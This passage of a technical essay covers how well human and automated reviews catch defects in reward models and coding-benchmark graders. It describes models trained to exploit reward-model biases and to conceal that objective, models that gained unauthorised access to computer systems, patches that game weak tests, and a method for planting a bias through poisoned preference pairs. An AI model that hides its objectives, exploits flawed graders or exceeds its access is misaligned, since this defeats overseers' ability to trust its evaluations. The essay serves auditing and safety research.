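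After the repair, accuracy on the reward model's ordinary test set went from 78.48% to 78.61%, which revealed neither the effect of the 15,000 corrective pairs nor the new exploits. To judge a repair, a team needs to test for the specific defect and then check again how a policy behaves when optimized against the repaired model.

### A procedure for closing a flag

The following procedure draws on these failures. No one has tested it as a whole.

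1. The person who raises a flag records an example that someone else can run, such as a pair of responses with their scores, and states what the grader should have done.
2. Anyone who wants to dismiss the flag has to supply evidence as well. This could be a set of new pairs on which the suspected attribute makes no difference, or a written requirement showing that the grader is right. "Looks fine" is not enough.
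3. A second person, who neither built the grader nor proposed the dismissal, confirms or reopens it.
4. Before changing anything, the team writes a test that fails on the current grader. After the repair, the test has to pass, and known good work still has to get full credit.
5. Someone reviews the repaired grader again.

How much evidence a dismissal needs depends on the cost of being wrong. If a flag has probability *p* of being real, checking it costs *c*, and a defect that escapes costs *L*, then the check is worthwhile when

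$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a check takes 2 hours and a late repair takes 100, any flag with more than a 2% chance of being real is worth checking. A team that can't check every flag above that threshold should leave the unchecked ones open and keep the affected environments out of training. If it closes them to shorten the list, it has no record of which defects it may be training on.

For a learned reward model, the test in step 4 is a set of pairs, and it should include some that the team did not use in the retraining. Otherwise the model could pass after learning only the retraining pairs. The team also has to rerun its earlier tests, because retraining can change the score of any response. Retraining normally changes nearly all of a model's weights, so a retrained reward model needs a full second review under Fagan's 5% rule for repaired material.

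The second reviewers should also draw up their own list of material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of search. The company had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and had found three. In August staff discovered a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had left out, so rereading the original 141,000 would not have found it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

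### From 40 flags to 18 defects removed

Suppose the review of a medical reward model, with its rubric and grader code, produces 40 flags, five of which are duplicates. Of the remaining 35, 21 are real defects and 14 are false alarms, though the team doesn't know this yet. The numbers in this example are invented, but the rate of faulty repairs is close to published rates.

| Step | Real defects still in hand | False alarms still in hand |
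|---|---|---|
| Merge the duplicates | 21 | 14 |
| First person accepts 18 flags and dismisses 17 | 16 | 2 |
| Second person reopens 4 of the dismissals | 20 | 2 |
| Team tries to write a failing test for each flag | 20 | 0 |
| Team postpones 2 repairs that need new preference data | 18 | 0 |

One of the four reopened flags is a claim that the reward model favours answers ending with advice to see a doctor. The first person dismissed the flag because the advice is harmless. The second person added this advice to 100 answers that gave a dangerous dose, and 30 of them then outscored the correct answer.

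The team repairs the 18 defects, but 3 of the first attempts are faulty. The tests expose two of these, and the team redoes them. The third passes its test because the programmer fixed only the wording used in the test. The repeat review catches this one and a new defect introduced by another repair, and the team fixes both. It has now removed 18 of the 21 defects that the reviewers found, or 86%.

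Without the second person, the tests and the repeat review, the team would have started with 16 real defects and postponed the same 2. If one in six of the remaining 14 repairs had failed unnoticed, the team would have removed about 12 defects, or 57% of those found. It would also have changed two parts of the grader that were sound.

If the grader had 50 defects in all, the review detected 42% of them with or without the procedure. The team removed 36% of the defects with the procedure and would have removed about 24% without it.

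## Measuring what a review missed

In the last example, we could calculate that the reviewers detected 42% of the defects because the total was fixed at 50. A real team knows only what its reviewers found. To estimate what they missed, it can plant defects and count how many the reviewers find, or have reviewers work separately and measure how much their findings overlap. Both methods tend to overestimate the share of defects the review caught.

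### Counting planted defects

If a colleague outside the review plants 20 defects in a grader and the reviewers find 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%. With so few defects, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the review could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths of such defects. Finding 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 50% and 69%.

Planted defects also give an estimate of how many real ones remain. If the reviewers found 21 real defects, as in the last example, and real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the grader had about 21/0.6 = 35 real defects, so about 14 remain. The ends of the interval give totals of 27 and 54, leaving 6 or 33. Mills proposed this method for software testing in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues,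 2001).

The swapped pairs in the 600-pair schedule measure only how often reviewers catch errors they are shown. A rare bias in the grader may not show up in any of the pairs they read. To measure how often review misses defects for that reason too, the team has to plant a defect in the grader itself.

### Estimating the total from overlap

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. In a review, each reviewer's list of defects is one catch. If the first reviewer finds *n*₁ defects, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the Lincoln-Petersen formula estimates the total as

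$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects. If the second reviewer's 10 are also half of all the defects, there are 20 in total. The two reviewers together found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 of them, or 80%, and missed 4. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting an interval alongside the estimate. Here a common approximation gives an interval of about 17 to 31 defects, so the pair could have missed anywhere from about 1 to 15.

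The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The material stays the same for both reviewers, and nobody repairs or adds defects in between.
- The reviewers work separately and don't share findings.
- For any one reviewer, every defect is equally easy to find. One reviewer may still be better than the other.
- The team can tell when both reviewers have found the same defect.

The last assumption is easy to meet for a bug on line 40 of a script but hard for a learned bias, because two reviewers may describe the same bias differently. One may write that the model rewards long answers, and the other that it rewards irrelevant history. If the team fails to match two of the six shared defects in the example, *m* falls to 4 and the estimate rises from 20 to 30. The team therefore has to merge the lists carefully before applying the formula.

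### Why unequal difficulty makes the total too low

When some defects are easier to find than others, both reviewers mostly find the easy ones, so their lists overlap heavily. The formula gives a lower estimate of the remaining defects when the overlap is larger, so it tends to underestimate how many both reviewers missed.

Suppose grader code contains 40 errors, with the same split used earlier for planning, so each reviewer catches 75% of the easier half and 15% of the harder half. On average, each reviewer finds 18 errors, and 11.7 are on both lists. The formula estimates the total as 18 × 18 / 11.7, or about 28. Together the reviewers have found 24.3, so they appear to have caught 88% of the errors and missed three or four. They have actually caught 61% and missed almost 16.

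For two reviewers who find the same defects easy, the size of the error depends on how much the chance of detection varies:

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + c^2}$$

*c* is the standard deviation of that chance across defects, divided by its mean. In the example, *c* is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67, so the estimate is 31% too low. A defect that neither reviewer could recognise has no effect on the estimate.

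Reviewers with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one reviewer mostly finds bugs in code and another mostly finds missing requirements, their lists hardly overlap, so the estimate is too high. A team that has divided the work, as the previous sections suggest, should calculate overlap only between people who read the same material in the same way.

### Tests on software inspections

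Eick and colleagues first applied capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They did not know how many defects their design documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did. Their agreement is weak support for the estimates, since people who have overlooked the hard defects may also underestimate how many there are.

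Briand and colleagues ran a better test, using eight requirements documents that six to eight NASA professionals had each read alone. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects, all real mistakes from development that researchers had put back. They formed every possible team of two or more readers, estimated the total number of defects from each team's lists, and compared the estimate with the known number. The table shows the median error for three estimators.

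| What the estimator assumes | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defects equally hard, reviewers equally good | −36% | −28% |
| Defects equally hard, reviewers differ (as in Lincoln-Petersen) | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ, reviewers equally good (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

All the estimates are too low, as would be expected if some defects are harder to find than others. If the estimate of 20 defects for the pair who found 16 was also 45% too low, the typical error, the true total would be about 36 and their detection rate would be 44% instead of 80%.

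Briand and colleagues concluded that a team needs at least four reviewers, and recommended the jackknife estimator. In its simplest form, it adds to the *S* known defects most of the number *f*₁ that only one of the *k* reviewers found:

$$\hat{N} = S + \frac{k-1}{k} \, f_1$$

Four reviewers would find an average of 29.5 of the 40 errors in grader code, 8.3 of them on only one reviewer's list, and the estimated total would be 35.7. That is still too low, but much closer to 40 than 28 is. Individual estimates in the NASA data varied widely even with four or five reviewers.

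Briand and colleagues tried scaling up low estimates, using the typical error on the other documents to correct each one. With two reviewers, this multiplied the variance of the estimates by two to four. Estimates that had been far too low stayed too low, and those that had been slightly low became too high. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that unmet assumptions led to underestimates. Sorting defects into groups before estimating helped, but the sorting rule depends on past experience that a team reviewing its first reward model won't have.

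The reviewers' own estimate of how much they missed is an easy extra check. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' guesses about their effectiveness had a median error of zero, although individual guesses could still have been far too high or too low. Those inspectors were reviewing ordinary software documents, and people may be much worse at guessing how many learned biases they have missed.

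### Anthropic's auditing game

No one seems to have published a measurement of the share of planted biases that human reviewers find in a reward model. The nearest experiment is a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which participants audited a trained language model, not a reward model (Marks, Treutlein et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented these biases as fact, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, as well as new biases that it read about in a prompt. It had therefore learned something more general than 47 separate habits, and tended to produce whatever it had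 read that reward models prefer. The researchers also trained it to conceal this behavior.

Four teams who knew nothing about the model's training then investigated it. To succeed, a team had to attribute the odd endings of the poems to the supposed biases of reward models and identify more than 90% of those biases. The table shows how long each team took to discover the information about biases, or how long it worked without finding it.

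| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | Could only send prompts and read answers | Did not find it | Over 70 |

In Team 1, one researcher made the discovery alone by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which internal features became active. One of those features was also active on the synthetic documents, which revealed the secret.

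Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd behaviours. The team traced one of these, an abrupt change of subject, to an internal feature. Examining similar features led the team to tags the researchers had left in the training data by mistake, which it used to elicit more odd behaviours. When the team then gave the model a prompt listing the behaviours it had found, a feature linked to the documents activated.

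Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer as if the model were privately planning what not to mention, then let the model continue. In hundreds of samples, some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Before searching the training data for those terms, the team searched for a fictional name it had noticed and found a synthetic document. The language model that wrote the synthetic documents had reused the same few names.

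Team 4 had no training data to search. It noticed many oddities but could not rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained each one in directly. It identified less than 15% of the behaviours.

### What the game can and cannot measure

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 30% to 95%. That range is calculated as if the teams were interchangeable, although they had different access, sizes and amounts of time. All three teams with the training data succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 44%.

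A team's success rate also differs from the share of defects it finds. Once a team had found one synthetic document, it could find the rest of the biases by searching the data or asking the model to list them. Finding all 52 biases was therefore closer to making one discovery than 52. The defects in a real reward model may have nothing in common, so finding one may not lead to the others.

The training data also made the task easier than a real audit, because about one text in 10,000 in the main collection stated the secret outright. Preference datasets don't come with documents that explain what the reward model will learn from them. When the researchers later ran an ordinary semantic search with Team 1's sentence as the query, a synthetic document came up in 20th place.

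The teams also knew there was something to find. The organisers said in the instructions that they believed they knew the correct answers, and the phrase in Team 1's successful prompt came from those instructions. Reviewers of a real reward model don't know whether there is anything to find, and may stop after a few days without finding a defect.

Team 4's result is the most relevant to people who read only a policy's outputs, but it isn't a reliable measure of the detection rate either. The scoring rules deducted a point for each listed behaviour that had a different cause, so a team that hadn't worked out the cause had good reason to leave out some of the odd behaviours it noticed. The model had also learned to conceal its objective, which a reward model does not do.

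### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model. Before they trained the model to hide its objective, an automated interrogator could often get it to mention the biases. After that training, the interrogator almost never succeeded, even when it knew the secret or could write the start of the model's answer, which is the kind of method that had worked for Team 3.

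Two other simple methods also failed. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it complete a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. In the original study, these methods had exposed the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses the replicated model as its main test, reports 0% detection accuracy for standard techniques.

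Looking inside the model worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimals or recommended films. They did not run a game with human teams, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have noticed it. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that comparing the model's word probabilities before and after this training turns up words linked to many of the biases, along with "AI", their common theme. A developer usually has both versions and could make the same comparison for a policy.

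### Planting a bias in a reward model

To plant a defect, a team can restore an old bug in grader code or delete a requirement from a rubric. A learned bias has to enter through the training data, but this takes few examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every example containing lists or bold text from a preference dataset, then added pairs of responses that were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting.

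Formatting bias was measured using 200 further pairs that differed only in formatting. A reward model without this bias should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Formatted version wins, bold | Formatted version wins, lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

In a dataset of 70,000 comparisons, 0.7% is 490 pairs. The table also shows that a team can adjust the strength of the planted bias, which matters because a very strong one would be easy to spot. Planting several biases at once takes more care. When Zhang and colleagues added equal numbers of pairs with bold text and pairs with lists, the preference for bold text tended to dominate, so they used twice as many pairs with lists.

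Suppose a team building the medical reward model wants to know whether its reviewers would notice a bonus for answers that end with a date. The following procedure adapts Zhang and colleagues' method, though nobody has tested it on human reviewers.

1. A colleague outside the review takes about 500 answers that end with a date and makes a copy of each without the date. The colleague marks the dated version as preferred and scatters the pairs through the training data.
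2. The team trains a copy of the reward model on this data.
3. The colleague scores 200 new pairs that differ only in the date. If the dated version wins about half of the time, the bias did not take and the colleague has to add more pairs. The colleague also checks that the copy's accuracy on ordinary comparisons hasn't changed.
4. The reviewers examine the copy and its data as they would any other reward model.
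5. The team discards the copy, and trains nothing else on it.

Planting one such bias shows only whether the reviewers found that bias. To plant even 20 defects, as in the first example, the colleague would have to put several in each copy or train several copies. The colleague should also look for accidental clues like those in Anthropic's game, where the synthetic documents were next to one another in the data, shared names and had a recognisable style. The 500 near-identical twins in step 1 would look just as suspicious to anyone who sorted the data by similarity, so it may help to rewrite the rest of each answer slightly.

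### When planted defects are easier than real ones

In the 1980s, Musa and colleagues objected to Mills's method, arguing that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. In the running example, the reviewers found 60% of the planted defects but only 21 of the 50 real ones, or 42%. The team would conclude that 14 real defects remained when there were 29. Planting more defects of the same kind would make the estimate more misleading. If the reviewers found 60 of 100 planted defects, the estimated total would be between 30 and 42, a narrower range that excludes the true total of 50.

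The method used to plant a defect can affect the detection rate as much as the reviewers' skill. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used different methods to plant the same 14 behaviours, such as flattery and invented citations, in copies of one language model, then had an AI agent investigate each copy and make ten guesses. Averaged over its tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on copies that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had weaker training in concealment, and in 22.2% on copies that had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training in concealment. The researchers warn that even the harder copies may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose from training as a whole.

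Planting a defect can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that models with the same planted behaviour could differ greatly in their general abilities. In one published set, training had damaged the models so much that they no longer gave reasons for their decisions, and auditors did worse on them. The paper recommends averaging the altered model's weights with the original's, which keeps much of the planted behaviour and undoes some of the damage. This might work for reward models too, but the tests covered only language models that write text.

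Planted defects and capture-recapture can both overestimate the share of defects a review catches, so using them together does not correct the error. The first estimate is too high if the planted defects are easier to find than real ones, and the second is too high if some real defects are easier to find than others. If both give 80%, the true rate could still be well below that.

The team's own history is a better source of planted defects. The team can put back defects from earlier graders, as the researchers did with the NASA documents, and include both those that a review caught and those that surfaced only later. Planting only the caught defects would overstate the detection rate, and planting only the later ones would probably understate it. Mixing the two in the proportions the team has recorded comes closest to the real population, though it still leaves out every kind of defect that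 nobody has found yet.

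## Defects found after human review had passed them

Defects that real reviews missed also provide evidence, and nobody has to plant them. The best records come from coding benchmarks, because anyone can recheck their public tasks. These benchmarks use test suites as graders, so the results apply mostly to wrong or missing requirements in graders that people can read. For the reward signals used to train commercial models, the public record consists of a few reports of failures.

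### How 93 developers screened SWE-bench

In the benchmark SWE-bench, an AI agent gets a code repository and a problem report, and writes a patch. Hidden tests then grade the patch. These tests come from the change that originally fixed the problem, so they can check for details that aren't in the report. In one task, the reported problem was that a function ignored one of its settings, but the test required a deprecation warning in the exact words that the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

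OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of them rated it 2 or 3 on either point.

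The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other problems ruled out 68.3% of the tasks, or about 1,160. From the roughly 539 that passed, OpenAI chose 500 to form SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the most time-consuming ones as possible.

These were good conditions for a review because the developers had the original fix and a written question about the defect, and they saw flawed tasks often enough to keep expecting them.

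### The second look in 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of the 500 accepted tasks. The company picked tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flag they raised. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks the tests required one specific implementation, in 26 they checked for features not mentioned in the task description, and 7 had other problems.

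Some of the defects the first reviewers missed were of a kind they had been told to look for. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, which the 2024 reviewers worked from, warned specifically about tests that rely on a new function name. All three reviewers of this task still rated it acceptable. In another task, the tests cover all three bugs fixed by the original change, but the description covers only one.

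### What share of flawed tasks the screening caught

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the accepted set. If the second audit was right about them, this is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% flaw rate among the audited tasks can't be applied to the whole set, because the audit covered tasks a model had failed, and a model is much more likely to fail a task with unfair tests than a fair one.

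Calculating a detection rate also requires the number of flawed tasks that the screening removed. If the 39 acceptable tasks that OpenAI left out were flawed at the same rate as the 500, about 88 flawed tasks passed the screening. If no other tasks were flawed, the reviewers caught 1,160 of 1,248 flawed tasks (93%) if all 1,160 removals were justified, or 580 of 668 (87%) if half of the removals were false alarms.

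OpenAI called the filtering "likely to be overzealous", and a rule that removes a task on one flag out of three produces many false alarms. If each reviewer independently flagged 24% of the sound tasks, the three would have removed 56% of the sound tasks, and half of all removals would have been false alarms. A 24% rate isn't extreme, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the patches that their own projects had merged. If each SWE-bench reviewer had flagged sound tasks at that rate, the detection rate would be only 67%. METR's maintainers were judging patches instead of tasks, so the 67% only illustrates how much the detection rate depends on false alarms.

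These figures are all for three reviewers together. If three independent reviewers together catch 87% to 93% of the flawed tasks, each catches 49% to 59% alone, or somewhat more on average if some flaws are harder to see than others. The 49% to 59% range is in the upper half of the 36% to 59% range for single readers in the laboratory experiments on code.

### Flaws outside the 138 tasks

Later work suggests that more than 82 flawed tasks passed human review. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models from different companies read the description and tests of all 500 tasks. A task counted as flawed only if both models judged that its tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. By this standard, 117 tasks (23%) were flawed.

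On 206 tasks whose status was already known, the same procedure flagged 89% of the flawed ones and 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers the 117 to about 113. However, the known tasks were fairly clear cases, and the models may make more mistakes on less clear ones.

Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the unfair requirements in the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% now passed. When they forced the model to loosen the tests of unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed, so some of the increase would occur with any loosened test. The gap between the two figures is good evidence that most flags identify real problems.

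If 23% of the 539 tasks that passed review were flawed, reviewers missed about 126 flawed tasks. The table shows the detection rate under each assumption.

| Removals that were false alarms | 88 flawed tasks passed | 126 flawed tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% |
| Half | 87% | 82% |
| Three quarters | 77% | 70% |

Reviewing only the tasks that a model fails can also miss flaws because a model that saw the original fix in training can pass an unfair test from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced the parameter.

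Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier made a much lower estimate in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. The estimate rose to 10% when they assumed a similar pattern among tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved.

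Brand and Denain judged the tasks strictly to get an upper bound on the share that were flawed, yet eight months later the minimum was 16.4%. OpenAI's larger teams probably account for some of the difference. A team that calculates its detection rate from one quick follow-up check could be wrong in the same way. Assuming that 5% of the 539 accepted tasks were flawed and that every removal was justified, the screening would appear to have caught 98% of the flawed tasks.

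### Tests that accept wrong answers

The 2024 reviewers rated in detail whether the tests would reject good patches, but OpenAI's instructions had no corresponding question about tests that accept bad ones. A reviewer who noticed such a test could report it only by answering yes to a general question about "other major issues".

Rajan's audit looked for this defect by having AI models write wrong patches that pass. The first version, from June 2026, reported that a wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks. In the November version, Rajan reduced this to 11, or 22%, after finding that on three tasks every passing patch was the real fix. On 4 tasks, or 8%, a passing patch behaved wrongly on an input that the description mentions.

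Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset rather than a random sample, and dropped one because its reference fix did not work in the test setup. The remaining 49 all come from two of the benchmark's twelve repositories, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for all 500 tasks.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered the whole benchmark by having GPT-5.6 Sol attempt each of the 500 tasks twice, and 805 of the attempts passed. For each passing patch, an AI agent wrote new tests based on the requirements in the task description. The researchers kept a new test only if the reference fix passed it, and a second agent reviewed each failure. Of the 805 passing patches, 61 (7.6%) broke a requirement of the task. Each task had only two attempts, so these patches came from at least 31 tasks, which means that the tests for at least 6% of the benchmark accept a wrong answer.

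That 6% is lower than Rajan's 22% partly because the model in this study was trying to solve the tasks, while Rajan's attackers were trying to cheat. The 7.6% is also a share of patches, not of tasks. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) decline to pool results like these in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* because their denominators differ. The rate under attack may be more relevant for a grader used in training, since training rewards a policy for any exploit it happens to find.

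OpenAI's report doesn't state how many tasks the reviewers removed for accepting wrong answers, so readers can't calculate a detection rate for this defect. The 87% to 93% range therefore applies only to the defects the reviewers were asked to rate. A team that quotes a single detection rate for a review should list the questions its reviewers answered.

### Two lists of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

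After finding many flaws in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later it audited that one too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review identified 249 as broken.

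Two lists of defects could be used for a capture-recapture estimate. Both lists come from the same 286 tasks, so between 163 and 200 tasks must be on both. The Lincoln-Petersen formula would then give a total between 249 and 306 broken tasks. The upper figure is impossible because only 286 tasks were reviewed.

The more serious problem is that neither the agents nor the engineers looked at the 445 tasks that the filter passed. A broken task among them could not appear on either list, so the overlap between the lists does not depend on how many of the 445 were broken. The two reviews were also not independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. A team that wants to use capture-recapture on its own grader has to give its reviewers the unfiltered material.

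*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them (66%). Of these, 212 (29% of all tasks) had faults in the description or the tests. That is close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, so the higher total doesn't mean that OpenAI missed half of the broken tasks. In another 247, the main problem was the grading setup or the software environment. The remaining 21 were classed as miscellaneous and included some rewording that fixed no defect.

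The same review provides a rough detection rate for one kind of defect, tests that enforce an unstated requirement. Dan and colleagues ran two AI-assisted audits and had engineers judge every flag. The flags that the engineers upheld led to the repair or removal of 47 tasks with this defect. A final pass over the whole benchmark led to the repair of 94 more. The audits therefore caught about a third of the 141 tasks eventually repaired or removed, although some of the 94 later repairs may have been precautions.

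In total, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on this work. When they found tests that were too weak, they almost always discarded the task instead of writing new tests. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and got incorrect patches to pass the tests for 23 of them. One patch was supposed to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two that appear in the tests.

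### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare account of a reward defect that reached the public. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

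Before release, the update went through automated evaluations of skills and behaviour, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by internal experts, and a trial with a small number of users. All of these checks examined the trained model, not the new reward signal. The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. No release evaluation measured sycophancy, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

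Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against good numbers and decided to release the model. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

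The user trial was a poor check on this defect because users' approval was already part of the reward. People who give a thumbs-up to agreement will probably also like an agreeable model in a trial. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when reviewers share the labellers' preferences.

This defect is hard to classify as caught or missed, because the testers raised a concern but did not identify what was wrong. If their remarks count as a detection, the failure was in how the company judged them. The company could have followed up with little effort by running a few hundred prompts containing a user's mistaken opinion.

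### The goblin habit

OpenAI's goblin report, discussed earlier, also shows how long a harmless-looking defect can last. Staff traced the habit to the reward for a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI describes no review of that reward before training. OpenAI notes that the habit did not show up as a drop in an evaluation or a jump in a training metric.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

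Mentions of goblins became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked them to the "Nerdy" personality setting. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, making them nearly 80 times as frequent per response as elsewhere. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after the first count, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tested that model noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

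A reader of individual answers would have had little chance of catching the rise in "goblin" early, because one goblin in a metaphor is no reason to flag an answer. If the word's use had risen from 4 in every 10,000 responses to 11, for example, most people reading 300 responses would not have seen it at all. Counting words across all responses and comparing the counts between versions would have shown the rise clearly.

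The habit also spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it. Mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the "Nerdy" instructions as in answers written with them. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own outputs as training examples reinforced this. Reviewers who check a reward meant for one feature should therefore also sample outputs from the rest of the product.

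### Why incidents give no detection rate

Both of these reports are about defects that human review missed. Companies seldom announce the faulty rewards that reviewers catch before deployment, so the public record contains failures without the successes needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI mentions that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. One of them went badly wrong, but we can't infer from that how many defects its reviewers caught across all five.

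Suppose one company's reviewers catch 95 of 100 defects and another's catch 10 of 15. Both miss five defects, and two of the five become news. The two companies look the same from outside, although reviewers catch 95% of defects at one and 67% at the other.

Published incidents are also not representative of the defects that escape review. Flattery is easy for users to recognise, and goblins attract attention because they are funny. A reward that slightly favours outdated drug doses would do more harm, but few users would notice, and the company might never learn of it. Published incidents are useful as examples of how reviews fail, and a team can turn them into test cases, but they are poor evidence of which defects are most common.

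A few developers have published information about the defects they caught. Anthropic's account of its environment freeze gives the share of environments it flagged. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from collective rewards, gives more detail. The team audited its training environments before launch and kept auditing them during the run, using the policy's outputs. In that time it merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. One environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's version history, where the policy could look it up.

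Most of those 305 fixes probably addressed defects that the audit before launch had missed, though some may be improvements or repairs to earlier fixes. Calculating the audit's detection rate also requires the number of defects it found. Assuming all 305 fixes were for missed defects, the rate was at most 25% if the audit found 100 defects and at most 77% if it found 1,000.

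## A worked estimate for one reward model

Suppose the team behind the medical reward model wants to forecast what share of its defects a review will catch before deployment. Two programmers will read the grader code, other reviewers will check the rubric and run paired tests for known biases, and one person will compare policy outputs from early and late in training. The forecast multiplies each class's share of all defects, *s*, by the detection rate for that class, *d*, and adds the results:

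$$D = \sum_i s_i \, d_i$$

| Class of defect | Share of defects | Low rate | Central rate | High rate | Source of central rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in grader code and configuration | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Borrowed from code |
| Wrong or missing requirements | 25% | 25% | 50% | 70% | Measured, on test suites |
| Known surface biases | 25% | 20% | 40% | 65% | Judgement |
| Unlisted correlations | 20% | 2% | 10% | 30% | Judgement |
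| All defects | 100% | 24% | 42.5% | 64% | Calculated |

With the central rates, the sum is 18 + 12.5 + 10 + 2 = 42.5%, so the review should find 42 or 43 of every 100 defects. The shares and the low and high rates are judgements guided by the results below. Nobody has measured any of these rates on a learned reward model, so a reader who disagrees with an input can change it and redo the sum.

### Where the inputs come from

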